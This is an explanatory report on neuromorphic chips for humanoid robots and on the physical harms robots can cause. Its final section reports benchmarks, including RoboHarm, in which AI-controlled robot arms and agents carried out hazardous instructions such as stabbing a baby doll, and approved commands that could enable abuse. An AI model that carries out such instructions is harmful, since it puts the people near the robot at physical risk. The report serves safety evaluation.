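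Their network has only about 5,200 connections. At 200 decisions a second, it needs about a million multiplications a second, which a cheap microcontroller can handle. Stewart and colleagues point out that an ordinary embedded processor had already run a similar controller on the real robot in space. That processor would have been a far better baseline. The comparison also leaves out the host computer, which simulated the robot and supplied its sensor readings.

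Loihi 2 used less energy than the graphics card but was less accurate. In a half-metre undocking manoeuvre, its average final position error was 20 centimetres, compared with 2 centimetres for the graphics card. For a robot leaving a dock, that difference probably matters more than saving a fifth of a joule. The team suspects that small errors from rounding and spike encoding built up during the manoeuvre, and thinks better training could reduce them.

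*Benchmarking Spiking Neurons for Linear Quadratic Regulator Control* (Banerjee, Gava and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar trade-off in balancing a pole on a moving cart. A controller with few spiking neurons is imprecise. Adding neurons makes it more precise but uses more power and takes up more of the chip.

The baseline was closer in robust fitting, a common step in robot vision. When software matches points between two camera images, some matches are wrong, and robust fitting looks for the answer that fits most of the matches. *Event-driven Robust Fitting on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Nguyen, Doan and colleagues, 2025) compared Loihi 2 with a desktop Intel processor running a standard method. Loihi 2 used about 15% as much energy and was about as accurate.

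Loihi 2 also took longer, and the energy figures again exclude idle power, which adds more energy the longer a run takes. The chip's limited capacity restricted the test to fitting a straight line through 10 or 20 artificial points, with no camera. For 20 points, the design needs just 83 neurons. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the method on real photographs, but only by simulating the network on the Intel processor.

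*A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Nourse and Quinn, 2026) reports the largest energy ratios. Its network produces the kind of repeating patterns that could drive walking legs. A run of 150 steps used less than a millijoule on SpiNNaker2, more than 2 joules on an old desktop processor and at least 15 joules on a graphics card. But the graphics card took about 2.4 milliseconds per step whether the network's main ring had 4 neurons or 512, which suggests that it spent most of its time on overhead instead of arithmetic. Nourse and Quinn say they didn't fully optimise the software for each machine.

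Loading the network onto SpiNNaker2 and reading the results back used 10 to 100 times as much energy as the equivalent steps on the other machines. A robot that ran for hours would use that energy only once, so it matters less than the weak baselines. Nourse and Quinn are sceptical about spiking versions of classical controllers, which they say "provide minimal value when compared to modern low-power processors". They are more hopeful about networks that use the timing of spikes.

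### Playing air hockey

Air hockey suits neuromorphic hardware because the puck moves fast and the robot has little time to react. Romero, Korakovounis and colleagues (2025) describe a physical air hockey robot they built in *Low-latency neuromorphic air hockey player*. An event camera watches a small table, a spiking vision network on SpiNNaker hardware tracks the puck, and a flat five-bar linkage moves the mallet. Romero and colleagues criticize most neuromorphic benchmarks for using recorded data and overlooking delay and power, and they offer their table as a test bed.

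The robot's play is good evidence that spiking hardware can keep up with a real camera and machine. Showing an advantage over an ordinary chip would require testing that chip on the same table with the same camera. The robot mirrors the puck, and Romero and colleagues suggest having it also predict the puck's path, which might improve play more than a faster chip would.

Ambrosini, Blakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Training slow silicon neurons to control extremely fast robots*, trained a chip with 1,020 analogue neurons to hit a puck travelling at 1.0 to 1.5 metres a second. After at most 2,000 practice rounds, it succeeded in 96% to 98% of attempts. Success fell to 86% when the range of speeds was widened to 0.5 to 2.0 metres a second.

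The arm and table were simulated, and the chip chose between two ready-made movements 50 times a second. An ordinary computer supplied the puck's exact position and speed, turned them into spikes and adjusted the trained connections. The experiment didn't measure energy use or a rival chip's performance, so it supports the case for learning on neuromorphic hardware more than the case for its speed or efficiency.

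### Why a large robot model won't fit

Robot models have billions of parameters, too many to fit in the expensive SRAM on a single neuromorphic chip. In *Memory Wall is not gone*, Yousefzadeh, Sohail and Varbanescu (2026) argue that putting memory beside computation has replaced one bottleneck with another. Memory takes up more than 80% of the area of recent neuromorphic chips and uses most of their power.

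The chips also waste much of their memory. MobileNet, a small image-recognition network, has 4 million parameters. Running it on the first generation of Loihi took 16 chips, and the parameters filled only 0.9% of their memory. Cores come in fixed sizes, so a layer that doesn't fill its last core leaves some of that core's memory unused. Each spiking neuron also needs permanent space for its voltage, whereas an ordinary chip can reuse the same working memory for one layer after another. The two most efficient chips that Yousefzadeh and colleagues list filled just under 30% of their memory with parameters.

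The earlier estimate of 25 Loihi 2 chips for π0's three-billion-parameter vision-language model assumed perfect packing, so it now looks optimistic. At 30% packing efficiency, the model would need about 83 chips, and if it packed as badly as MobileNet did, it would need thousands. *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* allows 1 watt per Loihi 2 chip in the worst case, so 83 chips could draw 83 watts, about as much as the robot computer they were meant to replace.

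Waiting for memory to shrink probably won't help. According to *The Future of Memory* (2025), manufacturers can no longer make SRAM cells smaller, and the price per byte of DRAM has been flat for more than a decade. Magnetic memory (MRAM) is denser than SRAM and keeps its contents without power. But at the density Yousefzadeh and colleagues give, π0's vision-language model would need up to 2,400 square millimetres of MRAM, roughly three times the area of the largest chip that factories normally print. Reading MRAM also takes far more energy per bit than reading SRAM.

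Yousefzadeh and colleagues suggest stacking memory in layers above the computing circuits, or using spiking neurons only in the parts of a network where timing matters and ordinary units elsewhere. They also suggest attaching external DRAM, as SpiNNaker does, but this uses more power and slows the system down. Each of these could help, though mixing the two kinds of unit or adding external DRAM makes a neuromorphic chip more like a conventional one.

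### Phone chips, smaller models and computing elsewhere

Even some leading neuromorphic engineers now favour conventional chips for robots. Tobi Delbruck of ETH Zurich, who has worked on neuromorphic sensors for decades, writes in the workshop report by Fellous and colleagues that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back". Like the workshop, he favours smartphone processors. He also expects phones and robots to adopt the neuromorphic technique of skipping unnecessary work, so the approach would succeed even if neuromorphic chips did not. Yu and colleagues' largest model already skips work this way on ordinary graphics cards.

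Developers can also shrink robot models, as Multiverse Computing did with π0.5. At one byte per parameter, π0.7's five billion parameters take up 5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of many phones. But the model would run at a useful speed only if a phone-type processor could read those parameters fast enough.

Another option is to run the large model in a data centre and send its movements to the robot by radio. This works if each new block of movements arrives before the robot finishes the last one. If the connection adds 50 milliseconds to π0.7's maximum computing time of 127 milliseconds, a new block takes 177 milliseconds to arrive, well within the one second that a block of 50 movements lasts.

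In that time, a hand moving at half a metre a second would travel about 9 centimetres, guided by an old image. That may be acceptable when clearing a table but not when catching a glass. The balance controller has to run on the robot itself, because it makes a correction every 20 milliseconds and a distant computer would respond too late. The robot must also be able to stop safely on its own if the connection fails.

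### Where the advantage is real

A faster chip helps most when the rest of the robot is fast too. In *Event-driven Vision and Control for UAVs on a Neuromorphic Chip* (2021), the Loihi chip updated a drone's visual estimate 20,000 times a second, compared with 1,000 on an ordinary processor. This let the drone track a spinning pattern more accurately at high speeds. But the drone couldn't use most of the chip's speed because its motors took 100 to 150 milliseconds to respond. Cutting an update from 1 millisecond to 0.05 saves less than 1% of that delay.

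Some of the speed of neuromorphic systems comes from the camera. An ordinary camera taking 30 frames a second can miss a change for up to 33 milliseconds. A robot maker could avoid most of that delay by connecting an event camera to a conventional chip. Figure's humanoid already runs its motor loop every millisecond on conventional electronics. Loihi 2 needs 88 milliseconds for one pass through Eames and colleagues' plug-inserting network, which is too slow to keep a robot balanced.

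The energy case for neuromorphic chips is strongest in machines that spend most of their time waiting. *Drone Detection Using a Low-Power Neuromorphic Virtual Tripwire* (2025) describes a stationary sensor that watches for drones. Its event camera and neuromorphic chip together use about 10 milliwatts, compared with 2.64 watts for an ordinary neural network on a graphics processor. A 10-watt-hour battery would power the first for about six weeks and the second for less than four hours. The ordinary network detected drones slightly better, and the 10 milliwatts don't include sending an alarm, but the difference in power is large enough to outweigh both. A robot that sleeps until something moves could use the same design.

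For humanoids, then, neuromorphic chips are likely to be most useful in the skin and sensors. The planning and VLA layers need too much memory, and moving the balance controller to one saves almost nothing. Touch sensors produce a lot of data, most of it unchanging. A robot hand with about 17,000 touch sensors, as many as a human hand has receptors, would produce 34 megabytes a second if it read each sensor 1,000 times a second at two bytes per reading. Chips like the one in Innatera's fingertip could process those signals locally and pass on only the useful changes, such as a glass starting to slip, while a conventional computer ran the rest of the robot.

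## Robots that combine symbolic reasoning with neuromorphic chips

Although neuromorphic chips have little memory, some researchers want to use them for a robot's symbolic reasoning as well as for processing its sensor data. They have run small symbolic programs on real chips, and have connected several spiking networks to control a robot arm and a simulated humanoid. But the robots that come closest to combining symbolic reasoning with neuromorphic chips follow sequences that engineers chose in advance rather than making their own plans.

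### How neurons can hold a fact

A planner stores a fact as text, such as `(on cup table)`. A spiking chip has only neurons and connections, so it needs another way to represent the cup, the table and the link between them. Vector symbolic architectures give each symbol its own vector, a long list of numbers, and spread that vector across many neurons. Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Nanoscale Hardware*, suggest using more than 1,000 numbers per vector.

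In the simplest version, every number in a vector is +1 or −1, chosen at random. To compare two vectors, the software multiplies them position by position and adds the results. A vector of 1,000 numbers scores 1,000 against itself, but close to zero against an unrelated vector, because the matches and mismatches roughly cancel out.

The software links the cup to the table by multiplying their vectors position by position. This is called binding, and the resulting vector usually resembles neither of the original two. The software can then add several bound pairs together to store them in one vector. The example below stores two facts, "cup on table" and "book on shelf", using only eight numbers per vector.

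| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Table | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Cup × table | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Book | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Shelf | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Book × shelf | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Memory** (sum of the two products) | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
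| **Memory × table** | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 |

To find out what is on the table, the software multiplies the memory by the table vector, which gives the last row. Any +1 or −1 multiplied by itself is 1, so the table cancels out of the first fact and leaves the cup:

table × (cup × table + book × shelf) = cup + (table × book × shelf)

The second term is crosstalk, which is noise from the other fact. To remove it, the software compares the last row with every symbol it has stored. The cup scores 8, the book 4, the shelf 0 and the table −4, so the answer is the cup. The software then uses the original cup vector in the next step, so the noise doesn't carry over.

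Adding the vectors without binding them wouldn't work, because cup + table + book + shelf gives the same total whichever object is on the table. Multiplication also ignores order, so "cup on table" and "table on cup" would produce the same vector. One solution is to shift the entries of one vector by one place before multiplying.

### How errors grow with the number of facts

Suppose a memory holds *K* facts in a vector of *N* numbers. The right answer scores about *N*, while the noise is typically about √(*NK*). The right answer's score is therefore about √(*N*/*K*) times the noise, a ratio that shrinks as the memory fills up.

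With 1,000 numbers per vector and 100 known symbols, a memory holding 20 facts would almost never give a wrong answer. With 50 facts, about one answer in 30 would be wrong, and with 100 facts, more than one in four. Doubling the vector length roughly doubles the number of facts a memory can hold at the same error rate. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) derives bounds on the length needed for related tasks, such as testing whether a set contains a symbol.

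One error in 30 is too many for a planner. If a plan depends on 15 facts, the robot would read all of them correctly only about 60% of the time. Engineers can use longer vectors or divide the facts between several memories, but both options require more neurons.

Because no single number matters much, a few faulty neurons add only a little noise. Kleyko and colleagues propose the method for hardware whose parts are too unreliable for ordinary programs.

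### The Semantic Pointer Architecture

Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada built a model of the mind, the Semantic Pointer Architecture, around such vectors. According to *BioSpaun* (2016), its vectors, called semantic pointers, capture the main features of what an agent perceives, does and thinks. The vector for a cup can therefore carry some information about what a cup looks like, unlike a random vector.

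The group stores each vector in spiking neurons. Each neuron responds most strongly to vectors that point in a particular direction, and a weighted sum of all the neurons' activity recovers the stored vector. In *Neural Cognitive Modelling*, Stewart and Eliasmith use 3,000 neurons for a vector of 128 numbers. The group calculates the connection weights with a formula, so the network doesn't have to learn them by trial and error.

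The architecture chooses actions with a model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Every action is blocked by default, and the model unblocks the most suitable one. It gives each action a score, called its utility, for how closely the current state matches the one in which that action makes sense.

Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith's *Dynamic Behaviour of a Spiking Model of Action Selection* gives an example of three actions with utilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. One pathway adds up half of each utility and sends the total, 0.8, to all three actions as a blocking signal. Another pathway subtracts each action's own utility from its blocking signal. The signals are then 0.5, 0 and 0.3, so the second action goes ahead. If all three utilities were 0.8, this simple circuit would block every action, so the full model has another circuit that adjusts the signals.

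The model takes 34 to 44 milliseconds to move from one simple action to the next, and 59 to 73 milliseconds if the action also passes information between brain areas. These times come from the chemistry of real neurons, and a chip could be faster. Even at the brain's pace, the model could switch a robot between skills, but would be too slow to correct the robot's balance every 20 milliseconds.

*Spaun* (Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith, 2012) describes the group's best-known model, which has 2.3 million simulated neurons and performs six tasks, including recognising digits and answering questions. The model writes its answers with a two-jointed arm and needs no rewiring between tasks. Separately, Sen-Bhattacharya, James and colleagues ran their own model of the basal ganglia, built from a different kind of spiking neuron, on the SpiNNaker neuromorphic machine (*Building a Spiking Neural Network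 Model of the Basal Ganglia on SpiNNaker*).

### A plug and four sockets

Eames and colleagues came closest to putting a robot's symbolic control on a neuromorphic chip. Given a board with four different sockets, their robot arm has to put a plug into the one a user names. The team wanted Loihi 2 to run all the networks for finding and approaching the socket, and to control when each one ran, without help from an ordinary processor.

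The state machine has two stages. In the search stage, an attention network selects one socket and a classifier identifies it. If the socket is wrong, a neuron fires to break the attention network's focus, and a memory network stops it from returning to the same place. If the socket is right, a different neuron ends the search and starts the descent. The arm then moves down, steering by the socket's position in the camera's view, until the plug touches the board. A separate network uses force feedback to guide the plug into the hole.

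No single test covered the whole job:

| Part | On Loihi 2, with recorded camera data | Simulated arm, imitated chip | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the socket | Worked in some runs | About 90% correct | Nearly always correct, with ordinary software cropping the image |
| State machine | Ran | Ran | Not tested |
| Moving to the socket | Gave the right directions, with no arm attached | Reached the right socket in 68% of 250 trials | Always reached the board, about 4 millimetres off centre |
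| Inserting the plug | Not tested | Not tested | 70% of trials, on an older Loihi chip |

The classifier had an easy job on the real arm because the sockets were always in the same position when the camera viewed them.

The chip test did show that several different networks can share neuromorphic hardware and take turns. By neuron count alone, the roughly 30,000 neurons would fit on four Loihi 2 cores, but their connections filled 250 to 300 cores on two or three chips. The chips drew 0.88 watts in total. The paper's text calls this "sub-milli Watt", but it is hundreds of times more than a milliwatt. Eames and colleagues expect a graphics processor to need tens of watts for the same job, though they didn't build that version.

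Reliability was a bigger problem than power. Intel's software can lay out the same program differently on the chip each time, which slightly changes when the neurons fire. The classifier misclassified the Ethernet socket in many layouts, and the team's published example uses one that worked. The team also had to adjust 104 settings, mostly by trial and error, and 34 of them affected the attention network.

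Engineers could add a skill to TiPToP, the conventional planner described earlier, without retraining the rest of the system. In the spiking system, changing one setting could alter how the rest behaved, which undermines one of the main attractions of symbolic control. Eames and colleagues conclude that larger systems will need neurons that regulate themselves.

### A humanoid that walks and draws

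In June 2026, Eliasmith's group applied its architecture to a simulated humanoid, the Unitree H1. In *A Spiking Neural Architecture for Coordinating Arm and Locomotor Control*, Steffen, DeWolf and colleagues (2026) describe how the robot walks along a path, stops, draws a figure 8 in the air, pulls in its arm and walks on. They believe their controller is the first spiking one to combine walking and arm control on a full-sized humanoid.

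The arm controller uses 25,550 neurons to calculate the turning force for each of the right arm's four joints. In one test, the hand reached 16 targets in 15 seconds, coming within 4 centimetres of each. For walking, the team took an ordinary trained network with three hidden layers of 128 units and replaced each unit with a group of 20 spiking neurons. The spiking version followed almost the same path as the original, with slightly more sway, and groups of 10 neurons worked as well as groups of 20.

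The basal ganglia model switches between the two controllers. It receives one utility for WALK and another for DRAW, and unblocks the controller with the higher utility. But the experiment's script sets the utilities, so the robot doesn't decide for itself that it needs to draw, or work out that it must walk somewhere first.

The simulator also holds the robot's pelvis in place while the arm moves, because the system has no spiking balance controller for that stage. The walking network has been trained only on flat ground. Steffen and colleagues haven't yet run the system on a neuromorphic chip, although an earlier version of the arm controller ran on a Loihi chip and steered a simulated arm.

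The arm and walking networks together have about 33,000 neurons, slightly more than Eames and colleagues' system, so they might fit on a few Loihi 2 chips. How many chips they need would depend on their connections. Running them on the chips would save power but would not improve the robot's planning.

### A fixed sequence is not a plan

Both systems choose between stages or actions that engineers listed in advance. Such a state machine can respond to events, such as finding the wrong socket, but only in ways its designers provided for. A planner, by contrast, works out a new sequence of actions for each goal.

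Cotteret, Greatorex and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Representations Enable Robust Multi-Timescale Symbolic Computation in Neuromorphic Hardware*, ran a state machine with 23 states on Loihi 2. It reads a binary number digit by digit and ends in a state that gives the remainder after dividing by 23. For 92, it correctly ended at 0.

Each state is a pattern of activity that the network returns to when disturbed. An input silences about half the neurons, which lets previously hidden connections push the network towards the next pattern. The machine responded correctly to every sequence the team tried, and in simulation the method also worked with 300 states.

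The number of states a network can represent grows almost with the square of its number of neurons, but that is still too slow for a changing kitchen. The small kitchen described earlier has 600 possible states, and each new object multiplies that total by at least five. A state machine that covered every combination would need more than twice as many neurons each time an object was added. A planner avoids this because each of its operators covers many states.

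Stewart and Eliasmith's model of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle does more than follow a fixed sequence. It uses 150,000 simulated neurons and binds discs to pegs to remember unfinished goals, such as "disc 3 to peg B", while it moves smaller discs out of the way. It can solve the puzzle from any starting position, but they gave it 19 rules for a known strategy, and a different puzzle would need different rules. They also left out vision and movement. *The Architecture of a Biologically Plausible Language Organ* (2023) mentions another system of simulated neurons that plans how to stack blocks.

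### Searching for a plan with spikes

Spiking hardware could also search directly for a plan that satisfies a set of rules. Each possible choice gets its own neuron. In the five-block problem from earlier, one neuron might represent "at step 3, move b4 to the table". Neurons for conflicting choices suppress each other, and other connections encourage activity wherever a rule requires it. The neurons fire partly at random, so the network moves through different combinations and spends most of its time in those that break the fewest rules.

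In *Implicitly Parallel Neuromorphic Solver Design for Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Uludag, Akturk and colleagues, 2026), the chance of finding the network in a particular combination is proportional to e^(−*E*), where *E* is the combination's total penalty for broken rules. One whose penalty is 3 units higher is therefore about 5% as likely.

The five-block problem has 25 possible moves, since each block can go on any of the other four or on the table. A six-step plan would need 150 neurons for the moves, plus more for the facts at each step. Loihi 2 has far more neurons than that, but someone has to choose the number of steps beforehand. A random search of this kind also can't prove that no plan exists, whereas many conventional planners can.

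Uludag and colleagues tested their method on map-colouring puzzles in an ordinary software simulation. Letting the network hold several answers at once cut the average time per answer by a factor of more than 100. But the first answer usually took longer to arrive, though typically less than ten times as long, so a robot that needs only one good plan would be worse off.

Researchers have run other kinds of optimisation on real neuromorphic chips. *Solving QUBO on the Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Processor* (2024) reports that Loihi 2 drew an average of 2.62 watts on problems made up of yes-or-no choices, while two methods on an ordinary processor drew 88 to 98 watts. All three ran for the same length of time, and Loihi 2's answers were competitive in quality. But the conventional methods used only one core of a high-power processor, so a smaller chip would have been a fairer comparison.

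*Neuromorphic quadratic programming for efficient and scalable model predictive control* (2024) is closer to robotics. It uses Loihi 2 for a calculation that many robots repeat as they move, which predicts where possible movements will lead and chooses the best ones. On the largest problem, the chip's energy use multiplied by its running time was 520 times lower than a laptop processor's. The solvers stopped once they were within 8% of a reference answer, which may be accurate enough for some movements. The method optimises how the robot moves but doesn't decide which task it does next.

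Measured against the three milestones, none of these systems is a product, let alone a dominant design:

| System | What the symbolic part does | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Eames and colleagues | Moves through two fixed stages | Laboratory demonstration of the parts, but not of the complete robot |
| Steffen and colleagues | Switches between two actions | Simulation only |
| Cotteret and colleagues | Follows a fixed table of 23 states | Laboratory demonstration on a chip, without a robot |
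| Stewart and Eliasmith | Sets and remembers goals, using 19 rules | Simulation only |
| Uludag and colleagues | Searches for combinations that satisfy rules | Simulation only |

Other spiking robot projects from 2026 don't use symbolic planning. *Spike-driven Vision-Language-Action Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA built from spiking networks. *Spiking World-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a learned model that works on a real robot arm, but running such models on neuromorphic hardware is still a goal. *SpikingNav* (2026) describes an indoor navigation system whose vision network has been put on a neuromorphic chip. If spiking chips do spread through robotics, they may well do so without symbolic planning.

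### Planning on an ordinary processor

A robot could combine symbolic planning with neuromorphic hardware by using two kinds of processor. An ordinary processor would run the planner, and a neuromorphic chip would handle touch, fast vision and reflexes. If a glass began to slip, the neuromorphic chip would tighten the grip at once. If the glass fell anyway, the chip would send a signal that `(holding glass)` was no longer true, and the planner would search for a new sequence of actions.

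Eames and colleagues object that using ordinary processors to coordinate the networks gives up many of the advantages of neuromorphic hardware, particularly its low energy use and short delays. This could matter if the networks had to hand over to one another hundreds of times a second. But their own system took five or six seconds to identify the first socket, and a message naming the socket is only a few bits long, so an ordinary processor could handle the coordination with almost no effect on speed.

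The energy saving would also be tiny in a large robot. Suppose a planner runs on a 10-watt processor for two seconds in every minute, an average of a third of a watt. Figure's humanoid uses about 460 watts, so a planner that used no energy would add about 13 seconds to the robot's five-hour running time.

The split design is also easier to build, because it can use existing planners and their guarantees. Kleyko and colleagues noted in 2021 that most demonstrations of new brain-like hardware already left symbol processing and the order of operations to conventional computers. *Real-Time Neuromorphic Navigation* (2025) describes physical robots that combine event-based sensing with planning and control software.

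A very small drone might not be able to carry two circuit boards, but it might not need to. *SNAP-V* (2026) describes a single chip that puts an ordinary processor beside circuits for spiking networks. Innatera's Pulsar, the chip in the robot fingertip, also combines spiking neurons with conventional circuits. Eames and colleagues think putting both on one chip could have huge advantages over sending work to a separate chip. Running the planner on spiking neurons would make more sense if a robot had to search for a new plan many times a second on a very small battery.

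## How agents with bodies cause harm

When a robot misjudges where a bowl is, it usually only fails its task. The same mistake can injure someone if the robot is heavy, moving fast or holding a knife. People can also get hurt when a robot correctly follows a dangerous instruction, when an update changes its behaviour, or when an outsider takes control of it. Better planning software would prevent some of these injuries, and a more efficient chip would prevent fewer.

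### The energy in a falling humanoid

A humanoid carries a lot of energy simply by standing up. For a 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases

*E* = *mgh* = 70 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules

where *m* is the robot's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the height of its centre of mass. A 7-kilogram bowling ball dropped from 9 metres lands with the same energy. If the robot topples like a rigid pole 1.8 metres tall, its head hits the floor at about 26 kilometres an hour. Starting from a 5-degree lean, the fall takes about 1.3 seconds, which gives a frail person little time to move. Real robots bend as they fall, so these are rough figures.

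Brooks thinks the motors add to the danger. People walk on springy legs whose tendons store energy and return it at the next step. Today's humanoids are stiff, and when they start to tip, powerful motors pump in energy to recover their balance. Normally the legs push against the ground and get rid of that energy within a few hundred milliseconds. If the robot falls anyway, that energy swings its metal legs through the air.

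A full-size humanoid can do much more harm than the half-size ones many people have felt safe standing beside. Brooks warns that doubling a robot's dimensions multiplies its mass by eight, and with it the energy needed for the same movements. A fall releases sixteen times as much energy, because the centre of mass also starts twice as high. A half-size copy of the 70-kilogram robot would weigh less than 9 kilograms and release only 39 joules in a fall. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot, and expects no current design to be approved to share space with people.

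A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently from Agility Robotics, defends the company's Digit humanoid. The commenter says that its motors now imitate the fibreglass springs of older models, and that factories already accept robots kept in a separate work cell. The commenter also calls a 24-month plan for a humanoid safe enough to leave the cell "conservative", which would mean about September 2027, counting from the essay's publication. Brooks replied, "All future timelines are conservative until they are not." He was too close to a Digit when it fell a few years ago and hasn't dared go near a walking one since.

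Work cells are a good solution in warehouses but don't help in homes. Another response is to build lighter robots, which Brooks takes as a sign that makers agree with him. A 30-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at 0.7 metres would release about 206 joules if it fell, a third as much as the larger one. But such a robot couldn't support an elderly person getting out of bed, and elderly care is one of the main arguments for building humanoids.

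### Why cutting the power can cause a fall

Industrial robots have a red emergency button that cuts power to the motors. This works well for a wheeled cart, which rolls to a halt. But a humanoid stays upright only because its controller keeps correcting its balance, about fifty times a second in the robots described earlier. If the power is cut, it can collapse, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button.

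Brooks's previous company faced a milder version of this problem with Baxter, a factory robot with two arms and no legs. People often had a hand or arm underneath one of Baxter's arms, so a sudden drop would have been dangerous. The engineers designed a circuit that used the current generated by each unpowered motor as a strong brake.

Brakes like these might stop a humanoid's knees from folding, but a stiff robot stopped mid-stride would still topple. It could crouch before switching off if its sensors and balance controller still worked, but a fault in one of them might be the reason someone pressed the button. Brooks says no one has yet invented a solution for humanoids.

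### Kicks, collisions and lawsuits

Smaller robots have also hurt people, or allegedly done so. In *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy*, a Slovak news report, Herda (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid kicking a small child in the stomach at a public show, and asks who was to blame. Blame depends partly on whether the robot was following a learned policy, obeying a person with a controller, or replaying a routine, in which case it would have kicked whether or not a child was there.

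An Arizona woman has sued Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its delivery robots knocked her down in autumn 2023 while she was working as a parking attendant at a university garage (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026). *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) also reports that a New Jersey cyclist plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company over an alleged collision with a robot.

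No court findings support these claims so far, but the mechanism is plausible. A delivery robot doesn't need much energy to trip someone, and a 70-kilogram person who falls releases about as much energy as the humanoid in the calculation above. Limiting a robot's weight therefore doesn't remove the danger. Lawsuits and videos are a poor basis for estimating an injury rate because they don't show how many hours other robots worked without hurting anyone.

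### Whether models recognise physical danger

A robot can usually carry hot coffee across a room without hurting anyone, but it could burn a toddler by handing over the cup. The arm may use the same force and speed in both cases, so the robot has to understand the situation to recognize the danger. In March 2025, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* introduced ASIMOV, a test of this understanding. In September, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues described a harder version in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*

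The Google DeepMind team began with injury reports from about 100 US hospital emergency departments. AI models turned the reports into 319 written scenes and 287 short videos. In one scene, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model being tested has to choose the most likely injury, its severity, and the effect of telling the grandmother. Another 164 images come with a limit on the robot, such as a maximum load, and the model has to point to objects that the robot can safely handle. Human raters supplied the correct answers, and the team dropped cases where the raters disagreed too much.

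| Test in September 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Choosing the likeliest injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| Judging whether the risk is highly severe | 88.7% correct, average of the same models |
| Judging how an action would change the risk | 74% correct, best score |
| Judging the severity of the risk after the action | 66% correct, best score |
| Pointing only to objects within the robot's limits | Broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

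The models did best at the tasks furthest from a robot's work. GPT-5 was 40% less accurate with videos than with written scenes, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate. When asked to estimate the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos. Smaller models generally scored lower, but robots are more likely to need them because robots have to respond quickly using their own onboard computers.

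Google's newer models do better on safety tests. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 beat Gemini 3.0 Flash by six to ten percentage points on tests that included spotting hazards in injury reports, according to TechRound's *Robots that understand the world are coming*. In July, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reported that model's significant further gains in obeying physical limits and detecting people. The model could also halt a humanoid when someone came near and restart it once the area was clear.

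Timing remains a weakness. When ER 2 had to find the moment in a video when something happened, such as a cup filling up, it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. A robot hand moving at half a metre a second travels 48 centimetres in that time. In the model's official description, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells customers not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport. That seems to rule out much of the care work that humanoid makers have in mind.

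### Knowing that an action is harmful and doing it anyway

Recognising a hazard prevents harm only if the robot then acts safely. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) gave agents in a simulated environment tasks with obvious or hidden dangers. Even the best agents struggled to refuse hazardous tasks, and a better language model improved their planning but barely affected their safety. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes another benchmark, which scores perception, planning and execution separately on 1,350 hazardous tasks. Many agents perceived a hazard but still failed to plan or act safely.

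*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) examined instructions that would have a robot help someone commit abuse. It based the harmful tasks on research and FBI reports about technology used for abuse, such as stalking with tracking tags, according to IMPO's *Popular AI Models Aren’t Ready to Safely Power Robots*. Every model approved at least one command that could have caused serious harm, and all were prone to discrimination when they had personal details such as someone's nationality or religion, as King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports. The paper first appeared in June 2024, so the models it tested are now several generations old.

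Newer models still do badly when they control real robot arms. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a September test by the group Robocurve. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a robot model called MolmoAct2 each controlled a pair of arms and received five hazardous instructions. The instructions included stabbing a baby doll and putting a screwdriver in a toaster, according to *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026).

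In 300 trials the models explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task every time, and the other 280 trials produced only two refusals. (The 97% in Downing's headline must come from a slightly different count, since 22 refusals would leave 93%.) The task with the doll is hard to interpret, because a model that recognised it as a doll could reasonably conclude that nobody would get hurt. The toaster task is easier to interpret. A policy trained only to produce movements may have no way to refuse, so refusal is also a poor safeguard for that kind of policy.

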